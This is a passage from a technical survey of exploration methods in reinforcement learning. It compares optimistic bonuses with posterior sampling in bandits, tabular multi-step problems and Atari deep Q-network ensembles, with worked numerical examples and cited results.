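| 1,000 rounds | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

UCB already had 2.65 times Thompson sampling's regret with no delay, so most of the ratio between them is not due to late results. The longest delay multiplied UCB's regret by about 9.4 and Thompson sampling's by 6.5. Ten rounds of delay made little difference to either. In a second test, on real data from Yahoo's front page, UCB did well when results arrived every ten minutes but fell well behind Thompson sampling when they arrived every hour.

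An optimistic rule can spread its choices if it counts each one immediately and fills in the result later. In the navigation example, counting two drivers on the river road brings its score below the ring road's, so the third driver takes the ring road. Of the thousand drivers, about 17 take the river road.

The drawback is that the bonus shrinks before any evidence justifies it. By the end of the batch, the river road's bonus is about 3.5 minutes, as if its average came from 21 trips. The average still comes from only four trips, for which the bonus should be 8 minutes. If the road's true average is 23 minutes, its value of −23 is above its final score of about −24.5, so the score is no longer an upper confidence bound. The designer can make up for this by starting with a larger bonus, but the learner then explores more.

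### What the logs can't show

A company often wants to know how a new rule would have done on last month's visitors. The usual method reweights the records. Let $\mu(a)$ be the probability that the behaviour policy chose action $a$ and $\pi(a)$ the probability that the target policy would have chosen it. With $n$ records, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i)}{\mu(a_i)}\,r_i.$$

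Suppose a site randomly showed headline A to 90 per cent of its visitors and headline B to the other 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 visitors, 100 saw B and 8 of them clicked. To estimate how B would have done if everyone had seen it, we count each of those clicks ten times, which gives 80 clicks per 1,000 visitors, or 8 per cent.

An optimistic rule gives one headline a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0 each time. If A had the higher score throughout, the log contains no displays of B, and the formula gives B a click rate of zero, whatever its true rate. If the rule switched to B at noon, the log contains displays of both, but a difference in their click rates could come from the headline or the time of day.

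Chapelle and Li avoided this problem in their Yahoo test by using 34 million displays for which the site had picked an article at random. They replayed these records and kept only those in which the rule under test chose the same article. There were about 20 articles to choose from, so roughly one record in 20 matched. In an advertising test, the average display had 1,364 eligible advertisements and too few records would have matched, so they simulated the clicks instead.

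Thompson sampling leaves better logs because every option usually has some chance of being chosen. But the chance may be tiny for options that look bad. If it is one in 10,000, each record of that option counts 10,000 times, which makes the estimate very unreliable. The site also has to calculate the probabilities, which the algorithm doesn't need to make its choices.

### The cost of adding randomness

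Breaking ties at random loses no expected reward under the learner's own scores, but it doesn't help much with batches or logs, because exact ties are rare once rewards vary. A designer can instead replace a fixed share of the optimistic choices with random ones. This gives every option a known minimum probability, but the random choices keep losing reward indefinitely. With two options that succeed 60 and 50 per cent of the time, choosing at random in a tenth of the rounds loses 5,000 successes over a million rounds, compared with about 250 for UCB1.

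Choosing at random for a smaller share of visitors may be acceptable. In the advertising simulation, Chapelle and Li measured a regret of 32 per cent for purely random choice and 4.1 per cent for the best-tuned optimistic rule. Showing random advertisements to 1 per cent of visitors would raise the optimistic rule's regret only to about 4.4 per cent. But with more than a thousand eligible advertisements, each would get very few random displays.

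Optimism and randomness can also be combined. Chapelle and Li tested a variant of Thompson sampling that draws a value for each option but uses the option's estimated average whenever the draw is lower. Uncertainty can then only raise an option's score, as under the optimistic rule, but the choices still vary within a batch. In their simulation with ten options, the variant had slightly lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, and in the Yahoo test it also performed well when results arrived an hour late.

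## Small multi-step problems: bonuses that add up, and random draws instead

In most of the cases so far, a choice affected only the reward immediately after it. The commuter's choice at home is different, because the river road also takes her to a junction where she has to choose again. Even if she knows exactly how long the river road takes, she might have good reason to drive it if she has never tried the tunnel at the end. An uncertainty term that covers only the river road's travel time doesn't account for the untried tunnel.

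### A chest in the far corner

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this matters with a grid of $N$ rows and $N$ columns. An explorer starts each attempt, called an *episode*, in the top left corner. Every move takes her down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability, and she can open it only by moving right $N$ times in a row. Each move right subtracts $0.01/N$ from her reward. Every cell has one button for left and one for right, and she has to find out which is which.

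| How she explores | Expected episodes to learn the best policy | With $N = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best method for this problem | $(N+1)/2$ | 10.5 |
| Optimism | at most $N$ | at most 20 |
| One random draw of beliefs per episode | at most about $2N$ | at most about 40 |
| Greedy choice with random deviations | about $2^N$ | about a million |
| Greedy choice alone | no limit | almost never learns |

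A greedy explorer values the chest at zero on average, and the trip reduces her reward by 0.01, so once she knows which button moves her right from the first cell, she never presses it again. If she deviates at random, she reaches the chest only when she happens to go right every time, which would take about $10^{15}$ episodes with $N = 50$. Exploring only one step ahead doesn't help either, because after she has learned the buttons in the first cell, moving right there teaches her nothing more by itself.

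An optimistic explorer assumes that the chest holds treasure until she sees otherwise. Moving right from the first cell then looks worth 0.99, so she goes right wherever she knows how to and guesses where she doesn't. In each episode, she learns what the buttons do in at least one more cell on the way.

Her optimism works only because it affects her choice in the first cell. Suppose she instead used a bonus like UCB1's in each cell, based only on how often she had pressed each button there. The two buttons have almost the same estimated value, so she would press them about equally often. Half of her episodes would reach the second cell on the diagonal, a quarter would reach the third, and reaching the chest would again take on the order of $2^N$ episodes. To avoid this, uncertainty about the chest has to raise the score of the first move towards it, so the method must carry uncertainty back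 from later states to earlier ones. Osband and colleagues call exploration that does this *deep exploration*.

### Optimistic Q-learning step by step

*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin et al., 2018) does this with a small change to ordinary Q-learning. Each episode has $H$ steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, so an episode's total reward is at most $H$. The learner keeps a table of estimates $Q_h(s,a)$, one for each step $h$, state $s$ and action $a$.

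1. Every estimate starts at $H$, the highest possible value.
2. At each step the learner takes the action with the highest estimate, then observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It counts how many times, $t$, it has now taken that action in that state at that step, and calculates a bonus $b_t = c\sqrt{H^3\iota/t}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\iota$ is a logarithm that changes slowly with the size of the problem.
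4. It moves the estimate part of the way towards a target that includes the bonus:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_h(s,a) + \alpha_t\left[\,r + V_{h+1}(s') + b_t\,\right].$$

Here $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the highest estimate in the next state, capped at $H$. That estimate includes its own bonuses, so uncertainty about a later step raises the estimated value of the actions that lead there. An action that leads to an unexplored state looks valuable even if the learner has taken that action many times.

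The step size is $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$. It equals 1 on the first trial, so the first update completely replaces the starting value of $H$. With $H = 10$, it is still 0.1 on the hundredth trial, whereas an ordinary average would give that trial a weight of 0.01. Early targets are unreliable because they were computed from estimates of the next state's value that were still far too high. With this step size, roughly the last $1/H$ of the trials carry most of the weight. In earlier proofs for Q-learning with ordinary averaging, the number of trials required grew exponentially with $H$.

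The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. If the estimates for step $h+1$ are not too low, the target for step $h$ is not too low on average, and the bonus covers the sampling error. With high probability, every estimate stays at or above the true value. Regret is then at most the sum of the overestimates, which shrink as the counts grow. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ total steps, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{H^4SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

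Jin and colleagues contrast this with epsilon-greedy Q-learning on a "combination lock", where only one sequence of actions in the first half of the episode leads to any reward. If the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the learner finds the whole sequence by chance. With four actions and 20 steps per episode, that happens in about one episode in a million.

### Where to put the bonus

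Adding the bonus to the reward, as Sutton did in 1990, also lets it affect the values of earlier steps, because the learned values then include the bonus. But the learner receives no bonus for an action it has never taken, which was the problem in Rashid and colleagues' two-action example.

Jin and colleagues add the bonus to the learning target. Their learner uses each observation once, so this is equivalent to adding the bonus to the reward. The starting estimates of $H$ provide the optimism for untried actions. The two placements differ when a learner reuses old observations. It can recalculate a bonus in the target from the latest counts, but a bonus stored with the reward keeps its old size.

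The designer can also leave the bonus out of learning and add it only when the learner chooses an action. The Q-values then remain estimates of real reward, which is useful if someone later wants to run the program without exploration. But a bonus added this way doesn't affect earlier choices that lead to uncertain later steps unless its size already reflects that uncertainty. In the grid, a count of button presses in the first cell doesn't reflect uncertainty about later cells.

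### When separate doubts add up too fast

Carrying bonuses backwards creates its own problem because they accumulate. Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, object that most optimistic algorithms give each state and action its own bonus and then add these up, as if every estimate could be too low at the same time. That is far less likely than any one estimate being too low, which might well happen.

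In their first example, a learner chooses between a high road, which certainly pays 1, and a low road with $\tau$ uncertain steps. Its belief about the average reward at each of these steps is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\tau}$, and the steps are independent. Variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of the low road's total is

$$\sqrt{\tau\times\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\tau}} = \varepsilon, \qquad\text{whereas}\qquad \tau\times\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\tau}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{\tau}$$

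is what the learner gets by adding the separate standard deviations. If the bonus is $c$ standard deviations, the learner should take the low road only when $c\varepsilon$ is above 1. With separate bonuses it does so whenever $c\varepsilon\sqrt{\tau}$ is above 1.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $c = 2$ and $\tau = 100$. The right bonus for the low road is 0.4, which leaves the high road ahead. The separate bonuses add up to 4, so the learner takes the low road, although it has only about a one in 3.5 million chance of being better.

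Reducing $c$ to 0.2 would fix this case but spoil others, because no single value of $c$ suits both short and long roads. For example, a low road with a single uncertain step and $\varepsilon = 2$ has a 31 per cent chance of being better than the high road, but its bonus would be only 0.4, so the learner would never try it.

The second example spreads the uncertainty over places instead of time. One action pays 1 and leads to nothing more. The other pays nothing at once and leads to one of $N$ states, each with probability $1/N$. The learner's beliefs about the later reward from these states are independent bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviation $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. The value of the second action is the average over the $N$ states, so its variance is

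$$N\times\frac{1}{N^2}\times\varepsilon^2N = \varepsilon^2.$$

With $N = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, each state has a standard deviation of 2, but the average over all states has a standard deviation of only 0.2. The optimistic learner gives each state a bonus of $2 \times 2 = 4$, so its average bonus is also 4, when the correct bonus for the average is $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$.

Under Thompson sampling, the chance of taking the uncertain action would not depend on $\tau$ or $N$. Both examples hold only if the errors are independent, though. If one unknown cause affected every step in the same way, the standard deviations would add, and the separate bonuses would be correct.

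Osband and Van Roy (2017) make the same point geometrically in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* The plausible combinations of $S$ independent estimates form roughly a ball, but separate intervals for each estimate form a box around it. A corner of the box is $\sqrt{S}$ times as far from the centre as a side, and the optimistic learner plans as if the true values lay at a corner. They tested this with 1,000 episodes of data from a problem with no choices, in which one state led at random to many others and the average reward was 1/2. As the number of states grew, the optimistic estimate became far too high, even when the algorithm had the true transition probabilities, while values sampled from the posterior distribution stayed stable.

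### Adding variances instead

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, give an example in which two actions have equally uncertain values but very different bonuses. One leads to a single reward with variance $\sigma^2$. The other leads to a chain of $H$ rewards, each with variance $\sigma^2/H$. After $n$ trials of each action, the variance of both estimated totals is $\sigma^2/n$. The separate bonuses are

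$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\text{for the single reward and}\quad \sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{Hn}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{H}{n}} \quad\text{for the chain.}$$

The chain's bonus is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. With $\sigma = 1$, $H = 10$ and 100 trials of each option, the chain's bonus is 0.32 and the other option's is 0.1. The learner would have to take the chain 1,000 times to bring its bonus down to 0.1.

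Their remedy is to carry variances backwards. Q-values obey a rule called the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action is its expected reward plus the average value of what follows. The *uncertainty Bellman equation* has the same form:

$$u_h(s,a) = \nu_h(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'}\pi_h(a'\mid s')\,P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,u_{h+1}(s',a').$$

$\nu$ is the local uncertainty, which comes from the learner's limited data on the action's reward and next state. $P$ is the learner's average belief about the next state, and $\pi$ is the policy. The learner sets $u$ to zero after the last step and solves the equation backwards from there. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that $u$ is at least the true variance of the Q-value under the learner's beliefs, provided that average rewards have known limits and no state recurs within an episode. The learner then uses $\sqrt{u}$ as its uncertainty term, so it can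 explore deeply while keeping the bonus out of the Q-values.

For the chain, the equation gives exactly $\sigma^2/n$. But it doesn't fix the exaggeration in Osband and Van Roy's second example, because it averages the variances of the next states with weights of $1/N$, when the correct weights are $1/N^2$. With 100 states, it gives a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the same as before.

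In a simulation of the two-action problem, the single reward averaged 1, the chain averaged 0, and $H$ was 10. Over 500 runs, the learner that used the uncertainty Bellman equation quickly settled on the better action, while one with separate bonuses took much longer, even with a tuned bonus size. But the first learner also multiplied $\sqrt{u}$ by a random number at each choice, while the second was purely optimistic, so the result combines the effects of better uncertainty estimates and random choice.

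### One draw for a whole episode

Thompson sampling extends to problems with many steps. Before each episode, the learner draws one set of rewards and transition probabilities from its beliefs, works out the best policy for that sampled problem, and follows it for the whole episode. Within one draw, some estimates are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel, and the estimated total reward varies between draws by about as much as the learner is uncertain about it.

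The learner has to keep the same draw throughout the episode. In the grid, the explorer draws "treasure" half the time, and in those episodes she heads for the chest as an optimist would. If she drew again at every step, she would need to draw "treasure" $N$ times in a row to reach it, which with 20 rows would happen about once in a million episodes.

Osband and Van Roy prove that the average regret of posterior sampling is at most about twice the upper bound for any optimistic algorithm of a standard type, one that plans for the most favourable problem in a plausible set. The proof relies mainly on the fact that, given the data so far, the true problem and the drawn one have the same probability distribution. The best achievable value is therefore the same on average in both, and average regret comes only from the difference between what the chosen policy earns in each. Because the average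 is taken over the learner's prior beliefs, the result guarantees little for a problem with very low prior probability.

In simulations, posterior sampling and optimism differed much more than one would expect from a proof of equal rates. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) compares posterior sampling with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm from 2010, over 10,000 steps and 20 runs. On RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which the learner must keep going in one direction to reach the best reward, posterior sampling had a total regret of 68.8 and UCRL2 had 1,260. In a second version of the test, the figures were 106 and 3,640. On randomly generated problems, UCRL2's regret was about 6 to 15 times as high as posterior sampling's.

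Osband and Van Roy then measured how learning time grows with the size of the problem. They used chains of 2 to 100 states, with as many steps per episode as states, where only going right at every step earned a positive reward on average. They ran each algorithm with ten random seeds for up to ten million episodes, and counted the episodes until average regret fell to 0.1. The results closely matched these rates:

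| Algorithm | Growth of learning time with chain length $N$ | Effect of doubling the chain |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | $N^5$ | 32 times as long |
| Separate random noise for each Q-value | $N^4$ | 16 times as long |
| One draw of the whole problem | $N^3$ | 8 times as long |

The algorithm in the middle row also explores at random, but it does worse than drawing a whole problem because it adds independent noise to every estimate, without accounting for how the value of one state limits the value of the next. Shrinking UCRL2's plausible set, to as little as a hundredth of its proper size, sometimes made it faster but didn't change how its learning time grew. With the smallest sets, some runs never found the best policy.

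Another test suggests that UCRL2's fault lies in how it combines uncertainties, not in optimism itself. Osband and Van Roy drew several whole problems per episode and used the highest value that any of them gave to each action. This optimistic version performed almost exactly like a single draw, though it took more computation. UCRL2 is also a weak example of an optimistic method, since its guarantee was far from the best possible.

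### Bonuses based on variance

Osband and Van Roy expected that someone would design an optimistic algorithm as efficient as posterior sampling, but suspected that it would take too much computation to run. In the same year, *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) partly answered this objection with an algorithm called UCBVI. It estimates the transition probabilities, then plans backwards from the end of the episode, adding a bonus at each step. This planning takes about as much computation as solving a problem whose rules the learner already knows.

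The simpler version of UCBVI assumes only that the value of the next state lies between 0 and $H$, so each bonus is of order $H/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ trials. Over $H$ steps the bonuses add up to order $H^2/\sqrt{n}$. The better version uses the variance $V_h$ of the next state's estimated value. These variances can't all be large, because an episode that has already gone badly has little left to lose. Added over a whole episode, they equal the variance of the total reward (when the only randomness is in the transitions), which is at most about $H^2$. With the same number of trials at each step, the bonuses therefore add up to about

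$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{\frac{V_h}{n}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{H\sum_h V_h}{n}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{H\times H^2}{n}} = \frac{H^{1.5}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

This saves a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, which is ten for an episode of 100 steps. Azar and colleagues prove that when the rules are the same at every step, regret in long runs is then at most of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$, the best possible worst-case rate up to logarithmic factors. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the corresponding result for rules that change from step to step, and variance-based bonuses again remove the extra $\sqrt{H}$.

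The actual formulas show how cautious the simpler bonus is. Take ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode, a million steps in all and a 5 per cent chance of failure. The simple bonus is then about $1{,}500/\sqrt{n}$. No value can exceed 10, so the bonus carries no useful information until the learner has taken an action in a given state about 22,000 times. The variance-based bonus falls below 10 after about 250 trials, even when the variance is as large as it can be. (Some of this difference comes from looser constants in the simpler formula.)

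The guarantee reaches the best rate only in very long runs, once $T$ is above $H^3S^3A$. That is two million steps in this small example and 31 billion with 50 states and 50 steps. The guarantee also includes a fixed term of about 28 billion in the example, although the learner could earn at most a million in a million steps. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) improves the constants and points out a missing factor of $e$ in the original bound, but the minimum run length stays the same. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), later model-based algorithms, which also estimate the rules and then plan, reach the best possible rate even when data are very scarce. It is still an open question whether methods like Q-learning can do so in every case while still using little memory.

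Variance-based bonuses are smaller, but the algorithm still adds them up, so the fault in the examples remains. In the two-action problem of O'Donoghue and colleagues, each step's bonus already uses the correct standard deviation, yet the chain's total is still $\sqrt{H}$ times too large. As with the three-option linear bandit, an algorithm can meet a worst-case guarantee and still explore more than it needs to on easier problems.

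### Optimism from a quantile

*Quantile of Means* (Cassel and Rosenberg, 2026) reaches the same worst-case rate without calculating a bonus. For each state, action and step, the algorithm deals the observations out in turn to $B$ separate batches and estimates the value from each batch. It then uses an estimate near the optimistic end of the range. The paper uses losses, so lower estimates are more optimistic, and the algorithm takes the $(B/65)$-th lowest.

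This works because each batch has a reasonable chance of giving an optimistic estimate. The algorithm divides the sum of a batch by one more than the number of observations, which makes the estimate slightly too low. For independent observations of any loss that can't be negative, the estimate is then below the true average with probability at least 1/13. On average, at least $B/13$ of the batch estimates are too low, and with enough batches it is very unlikely that fewer than $B/65$ are. The $B/65$-th smallest estimate is therefore almost certainly optimistic, whatever the distribution of the losses. When the batch estimates are close together, it is also close to the average, so the amount of optimism adjusts to the noise.

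Cassel and Rosenberg prove that regret is also lower on problems with little randomness, and the algorithm again doesn't need to estimate any variance. They present this as the first proof that exploring with an ensemble is efficient in problems with many steps. The number of batches grows only logarithmically, and they call the extra computation negligible. But for the example above, with 100,000 episodes, their formula gives 557 batches. If the learner spread its trials evenly, each state and action would have about 5,000 observations at each step, or about nine per batch. The proof covers only problems small enough for a table, and neural networks add further difficulties.

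### What random draws still offer

Random draws do not have a better worst-case rate than optimism, and until recently they had a weaker guarantee. Osband and Van Roy had only conjectured that posterior sampling reaches the best rate, and only for beliefs that treat the transitions from each state and action as independent. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for any prior beliefs, including ones in which every reward and transition is related to the others. They could not simply reuse the result for UCBVI, because its optimistic values need not be the correct values for any single problem. The argument that matches a drawn problem with the true one therefore doesn't apply to those values.

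Random draws also work with Q-learning. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) applies Thompson sampling to the table of Q-values, with a bell curve around each estimate that narrows as the visit count grows. In experiments on a chain, a simplified version of the algorithm did better than the optimistic Q-learning of Jin and colleagues. The proof doesn't cover this simplified version, and the limit it gives for the full algorithm is worse than the one for the variance-based version of optimistic Q-learning.

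The next table compares the long-run guarantees for problems whose rules may change from step to step. It leaves out logarithms and the fixed terms that dominate in short runs.

| Method | Regret limit divided by the best possible rate | With 25 states and 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | $H\sqrt{S}$ or more | 125 or more |
| Optimistic Q-learning, simple bonus | $H$ | 25 |
| Optimistic Q-learning, variance-based bonus | $\sqrt{H}$ | 5 |
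| UCBVI, variance-based bonus | 1 | 1 |
| Quantile of batches | 1 | 1 |
| Q-learning with random draws | $H$ | 25 |
| Posterior sampling of whole problems | 1, averaged over prior beliefs | 1 |

The remaining practical advantage of random draws is that they account for relations between estimates automatically. If the learner believes that two roads share the same traffic, both come out fast or slow together in each draw, without anyone having to work out a joint bonus. An optimistic algorithm could in principle plan for the best problem within the ball instead of the box. But Osband and Van Roy point out that even for linear bandits, which have only one step, this kind of optimisation can be too hard for any known efficient method. Posterior sampling only has to solve one ordinary problem per episode.

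That saving depends on drawing from the right beliefs. Osband and Van Roy found their method robust to large changes in the prior, but some runs failed when it treated observed rewards as far more precise than they were. Goo and Hong assume exact draws and note that these may be hard to compute for a general prior. Random draws also share optimism's weakness on the three-option linear bandit. If the corner of the grid held only a map to a treasure elsewhere, neither kind of learner would go there to read it.

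## Atari games: uncertainty from several networks, and data that stays close to the current policy

The methods for small multi-step problems kept a separate record for each action in each state, but a video game has far too many states for that. Programs that learn Atari 2600 games, a standard test of reinforcement learning, usually receive the last four screens as 84-by-84-pixel images and seldom get exactly the same input twice. Exact counts would therefore be zero for almost every action. Giving all the actions the same bonus would not change their order, so the optimistic rule would almost always take the greedy action.

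Most of these programs build on the *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that takes the screens as input and estimates a Q-value for each action. The program stores its recent experience, often the last million steps, in a *replay buffer* and trains the network on random samples from it. Training on one screen also changes the estimates for other screens. This lets the program play from positions it has never seen, but the network doesn't record how often the program has tried each action. Researchers have mainly replaced these counts either by estimating them from how familiar a screen is or by training several networks and measuring how much their estimates differ.

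### Estimating a count

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe how to get a *pseudo-count* from a model that assigns a probability to every screen. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen and $\rho'$ its probability after the model has trained on that screen once more. The pseudo-count is

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

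If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count $\hat N$ is 2, as if the program had seen the screen on 2 of its first 100 steps. The program receives a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$. Hashing, which takes less computation, sorts similar images into the same bin and counts visits to each bin.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that these counts measure how unfamiliar a screen is, which may have little to do with how uncertain the agent is about its value. The agent gets a bonus for seeing new scenery even if nothing in it affects the score.

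### Differences between networks

*UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) takes the uncertainty term from the Q-values themselves. The program trains an ensemble of networks that start with different random weights, and takes the action

$$a = \arg\max_a\left[\,\bar Q(s,a) + \lambda\,\sigma(s,a)\,\right],$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average of the networks' estimates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\lambda$ plays the part of $\beta$. Here is an example with five networks and two actions:

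| Action | The five estimates | Average | Standard deviation | Score, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.06 | 10.01 | 10.06 |
| Jump | 8.0, 11.0, 9.0, 12.0, 7.5 | 9.5 | 1.73 | 9.67 | 11.23 |

The program jumps only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.3. In the Atari tests $\lambda$ was 0.1, so the bonus could change the choice only when two actions had similar averages.

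Those tests used ten networks and 40 million frames of play per game. The optimistic rule had the best score of four methods in 30 of 49 games. Another of the four used the same kind of ensemble without a bonus and chose the action that most of its networks rated highest. This voting alone beat the two older methods, so some of the improvement came from combining ten networks' estimates, which makes play more reliable whether or not the program explores better.

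A later comparison isolates the effect of the bonus. In *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of ensemble for 20 million frames on 49 games. All of them used the same learning procedure and chose actions by majority vote in the final evaluation. Scores are percentages of a human player's score.

| How the ensemble explores | Mean score | Median score |
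|---|---|---|
| Follows one network for a whole episode, no bonus | 553% | 36% |
| Adds the bonus only when choosing an action | 610% | 38% |
| Adds the bonus to the learning target | 765% | 50% |

A few games with very high scores dominate the mean. On the median game, using the bonus only to choose actions made almost no difference. The larger gain came from carrying the bonus back to earlier steps, as tabular optimistic Q-learning does. Bai and colleagues' program replays each stored episode from its last step to its first, so a bonus near the end can reach the opening moves in one pass. The bonuses add up over thousands of steps, so the program multiplies each one by only 0.00005.

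In the game Freeway, the ensemble scored 18.3 with neither the bonus nor the backward replay, 20.5 with the bonus alone, 21.5 with the replay alone, and 32.1 with both, so the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains. In Q\*bert the combined gain was smaller than that sum, with corresponding scores of 2,207, 3,285, 3,588 and 4,275.

Even without a bonus in the target, the spread of the Q-values reflects some uncertainty about later steps, because each network learns from its own estimate of the next state's value. The spread doesn't include the extra value of reaching a state where the program could try something new.

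A program that also learns a model of the game or a separate policy can measure uncertainty with more than one ensemble. *Planning to Go Out-of-Distribution in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the spreads of such ensembles on simulated robots. In one task the spread of the value estimates closely matched the spread of the predicted movements, while in another it conflicted with the spread of the policies. Two programs that both add uncertainty to their value estimates may therefore collect quite different data, depending on which ensemble they use.

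### The on-policy objection

The ensemble rule can end up collecting data only about what the program already does. The objection has four steps.

1. All the networks train on the same data. Giving each its own random sample would make them differ more, but Atari programs usually leave this out because, according to Bai and colleagues, it adds little to the scores. Only the starting weights differ.
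2. Training brings the estimates together for actions in the data. It also changes the estimates for untried actions, because all the outputs share most of the network, and it may bring those together too.
3. The spread is then about the same for every action. Adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged, so the program takes the greedy action.
4. The greedy action produces more data about the current policy, and the estimates for the untried actions remain untested.

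In the following example, the program has taken one action 99 times and has never taken the other two. The count bonus for an action taken $n$ times is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$.

| Action | Trials | Average estimate | Spread | Average + 2 × spread | Average + count bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 99 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Right | 0 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Jump | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

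The program goes left under the ensemble rule, even with a larger multiple of the spread, and right with the count bonus. Jump also keeps its full bonus of 1 until the program tries it, because training on other actions can't change its count of zero.

The second step is the most doubtful because it depends on how networks generalize, though it is more plausible when rewards are rare than in other cases. Osband and colleagues point out that if a program has never received a reward, every network in the ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the program has never visited. The spread of their predictions is then close to zero where exploration is most needed.

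Bai and colleagues' measurements offer weaker support. The average bonus in their training data started low, rose quickly as the program explored, and then declined, whereas a count bonus would have been largest at the start. But the averages cover only actions the program had taken, so they don't show the spread for untried ones.

The best evidence against the second step comes from Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of networks on the same data in the same order, but with different starting weights. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states, on average over 57 Atari games. The networks gave similar values to the actions that made up most of the data and less similar values to the others, which is roughly the pattern the optimistic rule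 requires.

This shows that networks trained on shared data can still disagree, but the spread in their estimates may be too small to guide exploration, since even a tiny difference can reverse the order of two nearly equal actions. Most of the 57 games also give rewards often. The objection therefore seems strongest for games with rare rewards, where exploration also matters most.

### Keeping the networks apart

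Osband and colleagues add a fixed random function to each network in the ensemble:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + p_k(s,a).$$

Training changes only $f_k$, adjusting it until the sum fits the data. Where there are plenty of data, $f_k$ cancels the random function $p_k$ and the networks agree. $p_k$ usually still affects the estimates where there are no data, so even if every reward so far has been zero, one network may value an unvisited state at 0.8 and another at −0.5. For linear models with bell-shaped noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a suitable version of this procedure gives exact random draws from the learner's beliefs.

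Their program explores by following one randomly chosen network for each episode, but its success depends on the same spread among the networks' estimates that the optimistic rule uses. They tested it with 20 networks on grids of up to 60 rows, using a version of the grid with the chest in the far corner, where going right at every step always leads to the reward. Ensembles did much better than epsilon-greedy exploration even without the random functions, but only ensembles with the random functions solved the large grids. Their learning time grew roughly with the cube of the number of rows.

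In a second test, a pole hung from a cart. The program earned a reward only when the pole was upright and balanced near the centre, and lost some reward for moving the cart. Only the ensemble with random functions ever earned a positive total. Ordinary ensembles clearly failed both tests, and in both, rewards were rare and early attempts lost reward.

Osband and colleagues report that UCB methods scaled much worse on the grid than their ensemble, even when the program knew exactly how often it had visited each state. Counts keep the program from neglecting untried actions, but adding up separate bonuses can make it explore far too much.

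### Bonuses that arrive after the first try

Reward bonuses also fail to encourage untried actions, but for a different reason. One popular version, *random network distillation* (RND), trains a network to predict the output of a fixed random network. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar screens, and the program receives it as extra reward. But as in Rashid and colleagues' two-action example, the program receives the bonus only after it first visits a screen, so the bonus doesn't encourage that first visit. Whether the program makes the visit depends on how the program's own network happens to generalize.

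Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call the missing property *first-visit optimism*. They found an example of lucky generalization in River Swim, where the best reward is upstream. With common starting weights, a network often gives higher values to higher inputs. In the usual version of the test, the input increases upstream, which makes some exploration methods look better than they are. They reversed the numbering to remove this advantage.

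The remedy of Rashid and colleagues is to add the bonus directly to the estimated value:

$$Q^+(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{C}{(N(s,a)+1)^M}.$$

$N$ is an estimated count, $C$ sets the size of the bonus and $M$ sets how fast it falls as the count grows. For an action with a count of zero, the bonus is $C$ whatever the network has learned. The program uses $Q^+$ both to choose actions and to value the next state during training, so actions that lead to states with untried actions also get higher values. It also keeps an ordinary reward bonus.

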